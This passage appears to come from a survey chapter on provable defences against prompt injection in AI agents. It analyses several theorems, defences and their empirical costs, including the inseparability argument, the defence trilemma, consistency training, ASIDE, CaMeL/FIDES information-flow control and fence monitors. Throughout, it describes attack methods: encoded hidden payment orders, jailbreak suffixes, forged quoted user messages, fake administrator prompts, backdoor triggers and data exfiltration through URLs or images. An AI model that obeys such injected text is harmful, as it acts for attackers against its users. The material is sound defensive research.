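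Even for ordinary backdoors, a search can find triggers that work without finding the ones the attacker planted. Maloyan searched for triggers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model from a 2023 competition, with full access to the weights. The triggers he found activated the hidden behaviour about 99% of the time, which is enough to refute an invariant. But the search recovered only about 17% of the original triggers, barely above the 14% baseline. Blocking every trigger found this way would leave most of the planted ones working.

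## Arguments that a trained model cannot guarantee the invariant

A failed search for violations doesn't show that the invariant holds, and no verifier can yet prove it for a large model. Some researchers argue that certain kinds of system can never have such a guarantee, however well developers train the model or filter its input.

### Semantic-faithful control

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make the most direct argument of this kind. Their property covers only a model's *control decisions*, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write something to memory. These decisions may depend on what the untrusted text means, but not on how it is encoded. Let Y(S,U) be the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible control decisions. The model has *semantic-faithful control* if, for every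 S and for every U and U′ with the same meaning,

Y(S,U) = Y(S,U′).

Pant and colleagues define "same meaning" narrowly. Two texts are equivalent if they differ only in encoding, for example because one is in base64 (a code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols), uses look-alike letters from another alphabet, or ends in gibberish. A hidden order to make a payment should therefore have exactly the same chance of success in plain English as in base64.

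Unlike PICO's invariant, this property lets an assistant use the emails it receives. However, an assistant that obeys every payment order in every email, whatever the encoding, satisfies it perfectly, so the property doesn't ensure resistance to prompt injection. Pant and colleagues' claim that any secure agent needs at least this property is also debatable, because an assistant that refuses all base64 requests without decoding them violates it, and that refusal is a sensible precaution.

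### The inseparability theorem

The argument that no ordinary language model can guarantee this property has three parts. The first concerns the origin of text. A model has one embedding for each token, so "please" starts out as the same list of numbers in the system prompt and in a hostile email. Suppose somebody has to guess from a representation inside the model whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, and both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

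½ (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. If TV is 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time. The error is zero only if the distributions don't overlap at all. For single embeddings, the shared vocabulary guarantees some overlap. Deeper in the network, where a representation also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues simply assume it.

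At the position where the model decides whether to use a tool, each attention layer takes a weighted average over both S and the untrusted text U. A model that gave the email no weight couldn't summarise it, so in any useful model the email contributes to the values used to compute the decision.

Finally, each request has a practically unlimited number of encodings, and developers can train the model on only finitely many. Correct decisions on those examples don't imply correct decisions on the rest.

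From these three parts, Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared network can guarantee semantic-faithful control for every input. They compare the problem to a buffer overflow, in which a computer that keeps programs and data in the same memory runs an attacker's data as a program. Processors eventually gained a way to mark parts of memory as non-executable, and Pant and colleagues want a similar separation built into language models.

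### What the proof establishes

The part of the argument about origin is weaker than it seems. Semantic-faithful control compares two untrusted texts, so a model could satisfy it without knowing where either came from. Origin may also be easier to recover than the argument allows. If the system prompt always fills the first 200 positions, a token's position shows whether it belongs to the system prompt, despite Pant and colleagues' objection that position shows only where a token is. They also object that an attacker can forge the markers that separate instructions from data, but the surrounding software can prevent any text in an email from becoming a marker token. The part about attention shows that the email can affect the decision, but not that its encoding does.

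The proof correctly claims that good behavior on a finite set of training examples doesn't establish that a model is invariant. It then concludes that invariance fails for some pair of texts, which doesn't follow. Testing three inputs of the absolute-value network in the first section didn't prove that its output never exceeds 1, but a verifier that read the weights could prove it.

The same can happen inside a shared network. Pant and colleagues claim that their result holds for any definition of equivalence that treats at least two different texts as the same. Suppose a model reads one character at a time, and its designer gives the Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic look-alike the same embedding. Every control decision is then exactly the same whichever letter the attacker uses, even though the model never separates trusted from untrusted text. A text with 20 of these letters has about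 a million equivalent versions, and comparing two rows of the embedding table is enough to verify the invariance for all of them.

The theorem excludes this example only by assuming that nothing except finite training enforces the invariance. Under that assumption, it establishes little more than that training on examples doesn't prove the invariance. It doesn't rule out training a model first and then proving the property from its weights, as verifiers already do for some image classifiers.

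The definition also has no tolerance. If base64 encoding raises the probability of a payment from 0.1% to 0.1001%, the model violates it. Pant and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, almost every change in the relevant internal numbers alters the decision probabilities, but they don't show by how much. "Almost every" refers to a continuous range of changes. Actual texts produce only isolated points in that range, and in principle all of those points could be exceptions.

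Real models do violate the property, however. Pant and colleagues cite meaningless suffixes, found by gradient search, that can turn a refusal into compliance. Each suffix that works on a model is a counterexample to semantic-faithful control for that model, so no general theorem is needed.

PICO encodes trusted and untrusted text separately, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. This doesn't make it secure, because its gate would still depend on training with a finite set of attacks. The theorem also excludes systems in which ordinary software outside the model decides which actions to allow. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes such a system and proves that untrusted text can't authorise an action. It doesn't prove that the text of the answers resists injection, but measured resistance was 94% in held-out tests and 87% against an adaptive attacker.

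### What the measurements support

Pant and colleagues compared the vocabulary of published system prompts with that of 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model's tokeniser, between 62% and 82% of the tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages. This confirms that the two kinds of text share embeddings, though a single shared token would have been enough to confirm it. The overlap doesn't show that a model can't tell them apart, since readers can tell English from French even though the two languages share an alphabet.

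The same data suggest that ordinary examples are easy to distinguish. Based on the reported token frequencies, the best guess from one token would be wrong about 26% or 27% of the time. If tokens were independent, using 50 of them would reduce the error to less than 0.2%. This is only a rough estimate because real tokens aren't independent, and it applies only to non-adversarial text because an attacker can deliberately imitate a system prompt.

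They also compared the internal representations of 300 system prompts and 300 user messages in Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure of difference, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.61 at the embedding layer, peaked at 0.91 in layer 8 and fell to 0.76 in the last layer they tested. They interpret this as substantial overlap throughout, but two groups that don't overlap at all can differ by 0.76 on this measure. The system prompts and user messages were also different texts, so the test can't separate the effect of a text's role from the effect of its subject and style.

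In the final experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B received a system prompt for a financial service with strict rules about refusals. Each input was the same ordinary question about investments followed by one of five attacks, including a fake message from an administrator and an instruction to adopt a new persona. Both models refused all five harmful requests, but several replies differed in length, warnings or the wording of the refusal.

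Pant and colleagues acknowledge that these changes don't violate their property, because the decision to refuse stayed the same. The attacks also changed the meaning of the prompt, so the property wouldn't have required identical decisions. The experiment shows that untrusted text affects the output, as it must in any useful assistant. The changed wording might violate the output form of PICO's invariant, depending on the tolerance.

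### The defence trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* presents an impossibility result for filters that rewrite prompts before the model receives them. Let h(x) measure the harm in the model's response to a prompt x, and call x safe if h(x) is below a threshold τ. A designer might want a filter W to have three properties:

- It is continuous, so small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to its rewritten version.
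- It leaves safe prompts alone, so W(x) = x whenever h(x) < τ.
- It is complete, so h(W(x)) < τ for every x.

No filter can have all three if h is continuous and the space of prompts is *connected* (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

The proof is easiest to see when prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, h(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The filter must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. By continuity, it must then leave 0.5 unchanged too. But h(0.5) is 0.5, which isn't below the threshold, so the filter isn't complete.

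The failure here is tiny, because a filter that replaces every number above 0.5 with 0.5 is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone and never allows a score above 0.5. If "safe" included a score of exactly 0.5, this filter would have all three properties, although that fix doesn't work for spaces of every shape. *The Defense Trilemma* accepts that the result is harmless when behaviour at the threshold is harmless, and recommends setting the threshold at a level where it is.

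A further theorem proves that some prompts stay strictly above the threshold, but it needs a stronger condition. Let G be the rate at which harm rises across the boundary, ℓ the fastest rate at which it changes along the filter's moves, and K the filter's Lipschitz constant. The theorem applies when

G > ℓ(K + 1).

To test the theorem, the researchers mapped prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid, according to how indirectly they asked for harmful content and how strongly they appealed to authority. They then simulated a smooth filter that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm fell fastest. G was 23.6 and ℓ(K + 1) was 1.77, so the condition held. The theorem predicted that three cells of the grid would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. This agrees with the theorem, but nobody would choose a filter that does so little to reduce harm.

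They also simulated filters that could jump towards safer cells. Before filtering, 66 of the 82 occupied cells were unsafe. A filter that could move prompts by one grid step left 55 unsafe, one with a range of five steps left 3, and one with a range of eight left none. These filters aren't continuous, so they don't contradict the theorem, but the results suggest that a designer may lose little by giving up continuity. However, moving a point on a map is much easier than rewriting a real prompt.

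Continuity and connectedness are poor assumptions for text. Two different emails differ by at least one character, with nothing in between. Every function on such a set is continuous, but the set isn't connected, so the theorem doesn't apply. *The Defense Trilemma* itself gives an example with only two prompts in which a filter has all three properties.

The paper addresses this gap by extending the harm scores of observed prompts to a continuous function on a connected space. The theorem then guarantees a failure somewhere in that space, but possibly at a point that corresponds to no text. A failure at such a point doesn't refute a claim about emails, as with the boxes of sentence embeddings in the verification competition. A real filter also need not be continuous on the larger space, because changing a couple of words can turn an honest email into a hostile one. The researchers checked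 their theorems with the proof assistant Lean, which is good reason to trust the mathematics but can't show that the assumptions describe real prompts.

A separate result applies to finite sets of prompts and does not require continuity. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must map two different prompts to the same one. For any unsafe prompt u, the rewritten version W(u) is safe, so the filter leaves it unchanged and maps both u and W(u) to W(u). This is desirable for the hostile invoice, because the filter should turn the invoice with the hidden sentence into the same invoice without it. However, the model's input then no longer shows whether there was an attack, so the software has to record any warning before it filters the text.

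### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make an argument that doesn't depend on embeddings, training or continuity. An employee asks an assistant to handle travel refunds, and an email arrives saying that the head of department has approved one. In one situation the claim is true and the assistant should pay. In the other an attacker has invented it. If everything the assistant can observe is the same in both, it must pay with the same probability p in both. It therefore makes the fraudulent payment with probability p and blocks the legitimate one with probability 1 − p, and

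p + (1 − p) = 1.

If fraudulent and legitimate refund requests look identical to an assistant, it will pay both at the same rate. An assistant that pays 10% of them lets through 10% of the frauds and blocks 90% of the legitimate refunds. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more. This holds for any decision-maker, including a human clerk, and better training can't change it.

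The proof is sound, but it assumes that the two situations are indistinguishable, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that some deployments may have no such pairs. A digital signature, a payment record or a phone call to the head of department can distinguish the two situations. They expect the problem to grow as assistants work with less supervision, because attackers can invent new kinds of claim and each method of checking covers only some claims.

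PICO's invariant is still possible under this result. An assistant that never acts on unverified claims has p = 0, so no invented approval can affect what it does, but it blocks every legitimate request that it can't verify. Semantic-faithful control is also compatible with the result, since it allows decisions to depend on what a claim means.

Their main experiment, by contrast, tested cases in which the assistant had enough information to decide correctly. The user had authorised only reading tasks, such as summarising emails, so sending an email was wrong whatever an incoming message claimed. Ordinary emails with false claims of authority made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message in 0.67% of cases. When an attacking model could revise its email after each failure, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user in a quoted thread,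 which the assistant treated as a real instruction. The theorem doesn't apply to these failures, so better training or design could in principle prevent them.

### Consistency training

Developers can also train directly for a form of invariance. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google models to respond to a request surrounded by misleading text, called a *wrapped* prompt, as they respond to the request alone. The aim resembles the comparison recommended earlier between an injected document and its clean version, but the experiments covered jailbreaks and flattery of the user's opinions, not prompt injection.

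In the output version of the method, developers train the model to answer the wrapped request the same way it already answered the plain one, so nobody has to write target answers. For jailbreaks, they used between 830 and 1,330 examples in which the model had refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one.

The activation version instead trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the plain prompt. The loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations, over all layers and over the final tokens that both prompts share. This is close to PICO's requirement that internal representations match, whereas the output version corresponds to D(F(S,U)) ≈ D(E_S(S)).

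The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Test | Before training | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm: successful attacks | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| WildguardTest: successful attacks | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The output version prevented most of the attacks, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Each test used only about 100 of these requests, chosen because they look harmful, so the increase in refusals would probably be much smaller in ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce it further.

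About 200 of the 3,108 attack prompts still succeeded, so the trained model doesn't satisfy the invariant even on this fixed list. An attacker who adapted to the training might do better. The method also preserves the model's behaviour on the plain request, so if that behaviour is unsafe, training makes it more consistently unsafe.

Similar outputs didn't require similar activations. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to resist a user's wrong opinion, training on outputs improved its answers but made its activations on plain prompts and wrapped prompts (those with misleading text added) less alike. In another experiment, they ran Gemma 2 2B on a wrapped prompt and replaced the prompt's activations with those from the plain prompt, at every layer and position. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. They attribute the remaining cases to ordinary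 mistakes and to the misleading text's influence once the model began to write its answer. A property that covers only the prompt's activations can therefore miss influence that enters while the model is answering.

Training against one kind of attack can also make a model worse at resisting another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had authorised only reading and an email falsely claimed authority, the original Llama model sent a message in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign did so in 88.2%. With neutral emails, the rates were 49.8% and 85.1%. On a separate set of 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent anything, but the original flagged 89.8% of the injections as suspicious and SecAlign flagged only 54.6%. A lower success rate for familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that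 a model will resist attacks that rely on plausible false claims.

### Marking data from the first layer

*ASIDE* changes how the model represents untrusted text. The surrounding software labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, splitting each embedding into pairs of numbers and replacing every pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The word "please" therefore has different representations in the system prompt and in an email. The attacker can't change the label by writing special markers, because the software assigns it according to where the text came from.

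The researchers applied the rotation to several open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions with no attacks. They compared them with the same models trained on the same data with markers around the instructions and data. The rotation raised the separation score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, with little change in usefulness for most models. It also lowered average attack success on four sets of injections:

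| Test | With markers | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out of distribution | 45% | 36% |

An older method that adds a learned vector to each data embedding, instead of rotating it, barely reduced attack success. It also gives the model a way to tell data from instructions, so having that information isn't enough if the model doesn't learn to use it.

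Pant and colleagues name *ASIDE* as an example of the separation their theorem requires. Its rotation addresses their point about origin, because a token's embedding indicates its role. But attention still lets the rotated tokens influence every decision, and only training discourages the model from following instructions in them. More than a quarter of the StruQ attacks still worked, even though these tests used fixed sets of injections and a single turn each.

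## Enforcing a related property outside the network

*ASIDE* and the other methods described so far try to change how a language model responds to a hostile email. A designer can instead assume that the model may output anything after reading one, and write the surrounding program so that this output can do only limited harm. The designer then verifies an ordinary program with explicit rules, and the proof can hold for any model, however badly trained.

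Putting these rules in the system prompt is not enough to enforce them. Shkolnikov points out that security engineers expect the component that enforces a policy to be tamper-proof, check every action and be small enough to verify completely. A written instruction to a model has none of these properties, because later text can override it and the model may overlook it.

### One email task from start to finish

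*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

The program attaches two labels to every piece of data. An *integrity* label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read it. Anything the program makes from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ana, Ben and the manager may read one email, and Ben, Dee and the manager may read another, only Ben and the manager may read a summary of both. If either email is untrusted, so is the summary.

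Before any model reads an email, a planner model turns the user's request into steps:

1. emails = search("Project X")
2. summary = summarise(emails)
3. send(manager, summary)

The planner receives the names "emails" and "summary" but not their contents. A separate *quarantined* model, which has no access to tools, writes the summary. The attacker's instruction reaches this model and may change the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan.

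The program then checks the labels before each tool call. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. The *trusted action* policy permits a call if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to make it nor the arguments that need to be trusted, such as the recipient. The *permitted flow* policy permits sending data if every recipient may already read it. An outgoing message must satisfy at least one of these policies. Step 3 satisfies the trusted action policy because the user's request determined both the decision to send and the recipient.

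If the planner had read the emails itself and followed the attacker's instructions, sending the top email to the outside address would violate both policies, because untrusted text influenced the decision and the outsider isn't on the list of readers. The program would block the call no matter how the attacker had worded the instructions. It would still let the assistant write to the manager, provided the manager is allowed to read everything the planner had read.

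### An exact invariant for the plan

In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) proved a theorem about a design of this kind, which they call *f-secure*. Its planner writes one step at a time. A security monitor gives the planner the trusted results of earlier steps and replaces untrusted results with references such as "output of step 1". A rule-based executor carries out each step, replacing any references with the data they refer to.

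Let q be the user's request and π the *execution trace*, the list of steps that the planner produces. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of all the information the system can reach. The theorem states that if Q₁ and Q₂ contain the same trusted information, then

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂] for every request q and trace π.

This property has the same form as PICO's invariant, but requires the total variation distance between the two distributions of traces to be zero for every text an attacker could write. It also compares plans, whereas PICO compares internal representations and replies.

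The proof is short because the monitor enforces the property. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The planner chooses each step from the request, the earlier steps and the trusted results. These are all the same under Q₁ and Q₂, so every factor is the same, and therefore so is the product. The proof doesn't depend on the planner's weights, so the company can replace the model without a new proof.

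When a step fails, the planner has to write a new one, which could break the argument. A hostile file that made a tool crash would affect the plan, even though the planner never saw the file's contents. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on the availability of tools and models. The theorem depends on that exclusion or on some other guarantee that untrusted text can't cause a failure.

Enforcing the exact guarantee can also withhold information that the task requires. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the assistant to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from colleagues, whom the user trusts, and one from an attacker. The monitor shows the planner only the colleagues' emails, so the attacker's instructions have no effect. But it would also withhold an honest email from an unknown supplier. If the only budget above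 $1,000 were in that email, the manager would not be notified.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the planner writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. Each value carries tags, called *capabilities*, which the interpreter checks against a policy before every tool call. An injection that reaches the quarantined model can change the value of a variable but can't send instructions back to the planner.

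The planner writes its program before any tool has run, so it needs the format of the results in advance. An ordinary assistant can work out the format after seeing a result. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks only after the researchers added the exact format of the results to every tool's description. Adding these formats is a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

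A fixed plan works for tasks that Costa and colleagues call *data independent*, meaning that the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve the task whatever the data contain. Storing results in variables and passing them along is enough for these tasks. A request to complete today's items in a to-do app is *data dependent* because the assistant can't know which tools it needs until it reads the list.

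Their own system, FIDES, handles some data-dependent tasks. It hides untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, but the planner can open one. Everything the planner decides after that counts as untrusted, and the policies restrict its later calls. The planner can also have the quarantined model answer a question in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker may control the answer, but can't put an email address or a new instruction in it. If a plan branches on three yes-or-no answers, the attacker can select among at most eight paths, all of which the planner wrote.

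A program that hides untrusted instructions from the planner can still be attacked if it stops tracking labels too early. *SPIDES* (2026), a study of assistants that operate a web browser, describes a defence that masks untrusted instructions but enforces no restrictions after the quarantined model returns data to the main model. An attacker can then insert false data instead of instructions.

Label tracking can also miss information that the choice of a branch reveals. Dongol gives the example of a plan that asks the quarantined model a question about an email and the user's private notes, then sends the attacker "1" or "0" depending on the answer. Both digits are public constants, so the message passes the label check. But a hostile email can make the answer depend on the notes, so the attacker learns something about them. Costa and colleagues prove that tracking of this kind enforces *explicit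 secrecy*, which covers data that ends up in a message but not information revealed indirectly, as in this example. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by also labeling values according to the conditions that controlled them.

### What the restrictions cost

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Under the same policies, a basic planner completed on average 8% fewer tasks than FIDES with GPT-4o and 16% fewer with OpenAI's o1. Those models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

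Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind have cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that this comparison is unfair because it counts only what the protected assistant does without human help, while letting the unprotected one take any action. Suppose an unprotected assistant completes nine tasks out of ten, but five of the nine include actions that a careful company would want an employee to approve. A protected assistant completes six without needing approval. The usual comparison puts the unprotected assistant ahead by nine to six, but counting only the tasks that need no approval puts the protected one ahead by six to four.

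They therefore count the tasks an assistant completes with at most k approvals. Their own design, Prudentia, gives the planner information about the labels and policies so it can avoid forbidden calls. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Part of the saving comes from letting the user approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a restricted tool, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving ten calls. This is risky because attackers can hide instructions in invisible text, and a user who approves such an email also gives the hidden instructions trusted status.

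A small recent test found a much higher cost for CaMeL. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on newly generated attacks:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor, a filter | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa, a filter | 7.5% | 40% |

Without a defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a sample of about 40 cases. CaMeL would then have failed once and PromptArmor three times, which is too small a difference to rank them on security. PromptArmor was clearly more useful, but its 7.5% attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested, and an attacker who adapts to the filter may succeed much more often. By contrast, CaMeL's restrictions on tool calls don't depend on how the attacker words an email.

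*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that in systems of several cooperating agents, giving the sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the overall loss of usefulness. The other agents can then read untrusted text without affecting a sensitive call, as long as the labels stay attached to the messages the agents exchange.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

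In all these systems, somebody has to decide which disclosures are acceptable. Noninterference is too strict for the calendar assistant in the first section. The classical alternative is a release policy, which somebody has to write for each task.

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, takes the policy from the task. It compares the assistant with a *reference agent* that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The assistant is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell apart two values of the user's private data, some email could have made the reference agent reveal the difference too.

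Suppose Alice has authorised her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that orders the assistant to send the calendar but doesn't request a meeting, and the assistant obeys. This doesn't violate relative security, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar by requesting a meeting.

Suppose the assistant also holds a private reset code from another task, and the attacker's email tells it to include the code. If the assistant obeys, relative security fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code. The assistant obeys an attacker in both cases, but the attacker gains something new only when it sends the reset code.

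The formal definition compares pairs of runs. Two runs with private data σ₁ and σ₂ *leak* the difference if the attacker sends the same text in both and observes different results. Relative security requires that

for every pair of assistant runs that leaks (σ₁, σ₂), some pair of reference runs also leaks (σ₁, σ₂).

The reference runs start from the same private data, but the attacker's email may be different in them, which allows the calendar reply.

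Relative security also allows more than it should. For example, a plan might let anyone email a guess at a four-digit PIN and answer "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the assistant send the PIN itself. For any two PINs, guessing one of them would tell them apart in the reference agent, so the assistant counts as relatively secure, even though the attacker now needs one email instead of up to 9,999. Dongol describes this weakness and gives a stricter version, *uniform* relative security, which the PIN example fails because the reference agent's email may depend on the attacker's email but not on the secret.

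### The fence theorem

A simple way to achieve relative security is a *fence*. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Dongol's example is an assistant that looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number, which would send the number to the attacker. With a fence, the monitor has already withdrawn the web tool, so it denies the call.

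The fence theorem states that such an agent is relatively secure for every plan, whatever text the model obeys, under these conditions:

- Each injection makes a single call, to one of the withdrawn tools.
- The monitor never gives those tools back.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but neither their timing nor the calls that the monitor denies.
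- The run ends. For an assistant that runs indefinitely, the theorem requires instead that the model can't keep obeying injections forever.

An injection can take effect only after the agent has read it, and by then the monitor denies the call. A denied call changes nothing that the attacker can see, so the proof lets the reference agent wait during that step. Both agents take all other steps identically. Every run of the assistant therefore matches a reference run with the same private data, emails and visible messages. This also proves the stricter, uniform property.

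Only a fence that takes effect no later than the first untrusted read stops every single-call injection. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its tools, an injection in the email can send the secret before the tools are gone. Giving up the tools between the two reads protects the secret, but not private data already in the agent's memory.

An assistant that has to reply after reading an email can't do so if a fence withdraws the sending tool. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and can't reply either. A monitor that denies every call is relatively secure, just as a PICO gate fixed at 1 satisfies the invariant.

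Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, to prove the theory and reach verdicts on 25 example agents. Claude Code helped write the proofs, which are about 31,600 lines long, but Isabelle checked every logical step, so a mistake is more likely in how the definitions represent a real assistant.

Several verdicts concern defences that companies might use. If a user approves the sending tool instead of a specific message, an injection can use that approval to send private data. Marking untrusted text fails in the worst case if the marking is reversible, because for any model that follows instructions in plain text, there is another that follows them in marked text. Dongol also modelled a reported attack in which an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub made an assistant publish private data in a proposed change to a public repository. A fence around the tool that proposes changes stops the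 attack but would also block a proposal the user wanted.

PlanTERS covers leaks but not *hijacking*, in which an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything, for example by deleting the user's files. A fence that covered the deletion tool would deny that call, but relative security doesn't require it to. PlanTERS also excludes side channels in general, probabilistic guarantees, multi-agent systems, and tools whose replies depend on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

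The most important exclusion in practice is the standard agent design, in which the model chooses every tool call and reads each result before choosing the next. Such an agent has no plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

### Separation inside the transformer

Some researchers have tried to enforce similar rules inside the model. Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, gives each token a trust level according to its source, with the system prompt highest and web pages lowest. An *attention mask* then sets the attention between certain pairs of tokens to exactly zero. The central theorem states that if token p has lower trust than token q, then

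∂H_q/∂e_p = 0,

where e_p is the embedding of p and H_q is the final internal state at q. Changing a word of an email therefore leaves every state that belongs to the system prompt unchanged. In PICO's terms, no email can alter E_S(S).

This guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because ordinary language models usually have it already. In the models Gupta modified, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the system prompt comes first, a later email cannot change the internal states of the prompt's tokens. Yet 54% of the attacks in one of Gupta's test sets succeeded against the unprotected model.

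The attacks work because the reply depends on the email as well as on the system prompt. Suppose the system prompt's state is always 1, the email's state is a number u between −1 and 1, and the position that produces the reply averages them. Its state is

(1 + u)/2,

which ranges from 0 to 1 as the attacker varies u. The trusted state never moved, but the output covers the whole range. Gupta gives each generated token the lowest trust level in the text before it, so a reply to an email has low trust and the theorem doesn't protect it. A mask could stop the reply from depending on the email only by preventing the model from using the email at all, and then it couldn't write a summary.

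Gupta's definition of the mask also contains an error. The formula blocks attention when the attending token has *lower* trust than the token it attends to. This stops the email's tokens from using the system prompt and lets trusted tokens use the email, the reverse of what the theorem requires.

Gupta reports no successful attacks in two sets totalling 346 prompts. This is better evidence than a handful of trials, but the attacks were fixed and not adapted to the defence. If the code follows the formula, user tokens can't attend to the system prompt. That may explain part of the result, because such a model would have trouble revealing the system prompt, but it would also have trouble following it. Gupta acknowledges that applications which deliberately combine system and user text would need changes.

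### Protecting actions and protecting text

In the project example, the manager may receive a summary that the attacker wrote, even though the plan and recipient were correct and every check passed. The f-secure theorem still holds, since the trace contains only a reference to the summary. For the invoice attack in the first section, these guarantees would stop an injection from adding a payment to the plan, but not from showing the employee false bank details.

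False text can also make an action that the user requested harmful. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice, and the plan takes a false account number from the email. A policy that requires a trusted account number would block the payment until somebody checked the number, but a policy that checks only the decision to pay would allow it. The payment's security therefore depends on which arguments the designer thought to protect.

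Shkolnikov treats the two problems separately. A monitor written in ordinary code uses only the sources' trust levels to decide which operation runs and whether the system may act. Because there are finitely many levels, Shkolnikov could check every case and prove that untrusted text can't change the operation or authorise an action. The result extends to longer chains of processing because combining more inputs never raises the trust level.

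For the text of the answer, the system first has the model rewrite each untrusted source as plain factual statements without commands. It then labels the sources by trust and asks the model to follow only the system's instructions. These steps raised the share of attacks resisted by an unmodified 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model from 27% to the 94% mentioned earlier, and the answers kept about 96% of their original quality.

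The same process makes the model attribute less trusted facts to their source. In Shkolnikov's example, a summary of the Sydney Opera House adds that guided tours are available "according to a web source". The share of such facts that the model attributed rose from 0% to 92%. For a fraudulent invoice, "the email says the supplier has new bank details" is much safer than stating the change as a fact, because it gives the employee a reason to check. But the attribution comes from the model, so it is a measured tendency and isn't guaranteed.

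### What these proofs assume

A proof about labels protects the system only if the labels are accurate. The f-secure design lets users mark colleagues as trusted, which is reasonable unless a colleague forwards an attacker's email or loses control of an account. The monitor would then show the attacker's text to the planner, and that text would count as trusted information under the theorem. Dongol similarly warns that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders isn't a trusted source.

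The planner must also interpret the request correctly. Costa and colleagues note that models misinterpret users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data are trusted. Every check may still pass if the planner sends the summary to the wrong manager.

*SPA* (2026) observes that policies with separate rules for each tool can express restrictions that simple labels can't, but the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete. A missing rule for one tool can undo the protection the others provide.

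The deployed program must match the one in the proof. Dongol lists seven conditions for this, most of which concern details outside the model. One requires every tool call and every read of untrusted text to go through the monitor, even when the assistant makes several calls at once. Another requires that showing the user a reply have no effect that an attacker can see, such as loading an image. The Superhuman assistant in the first section broke this condition by loading images that leaked private data.

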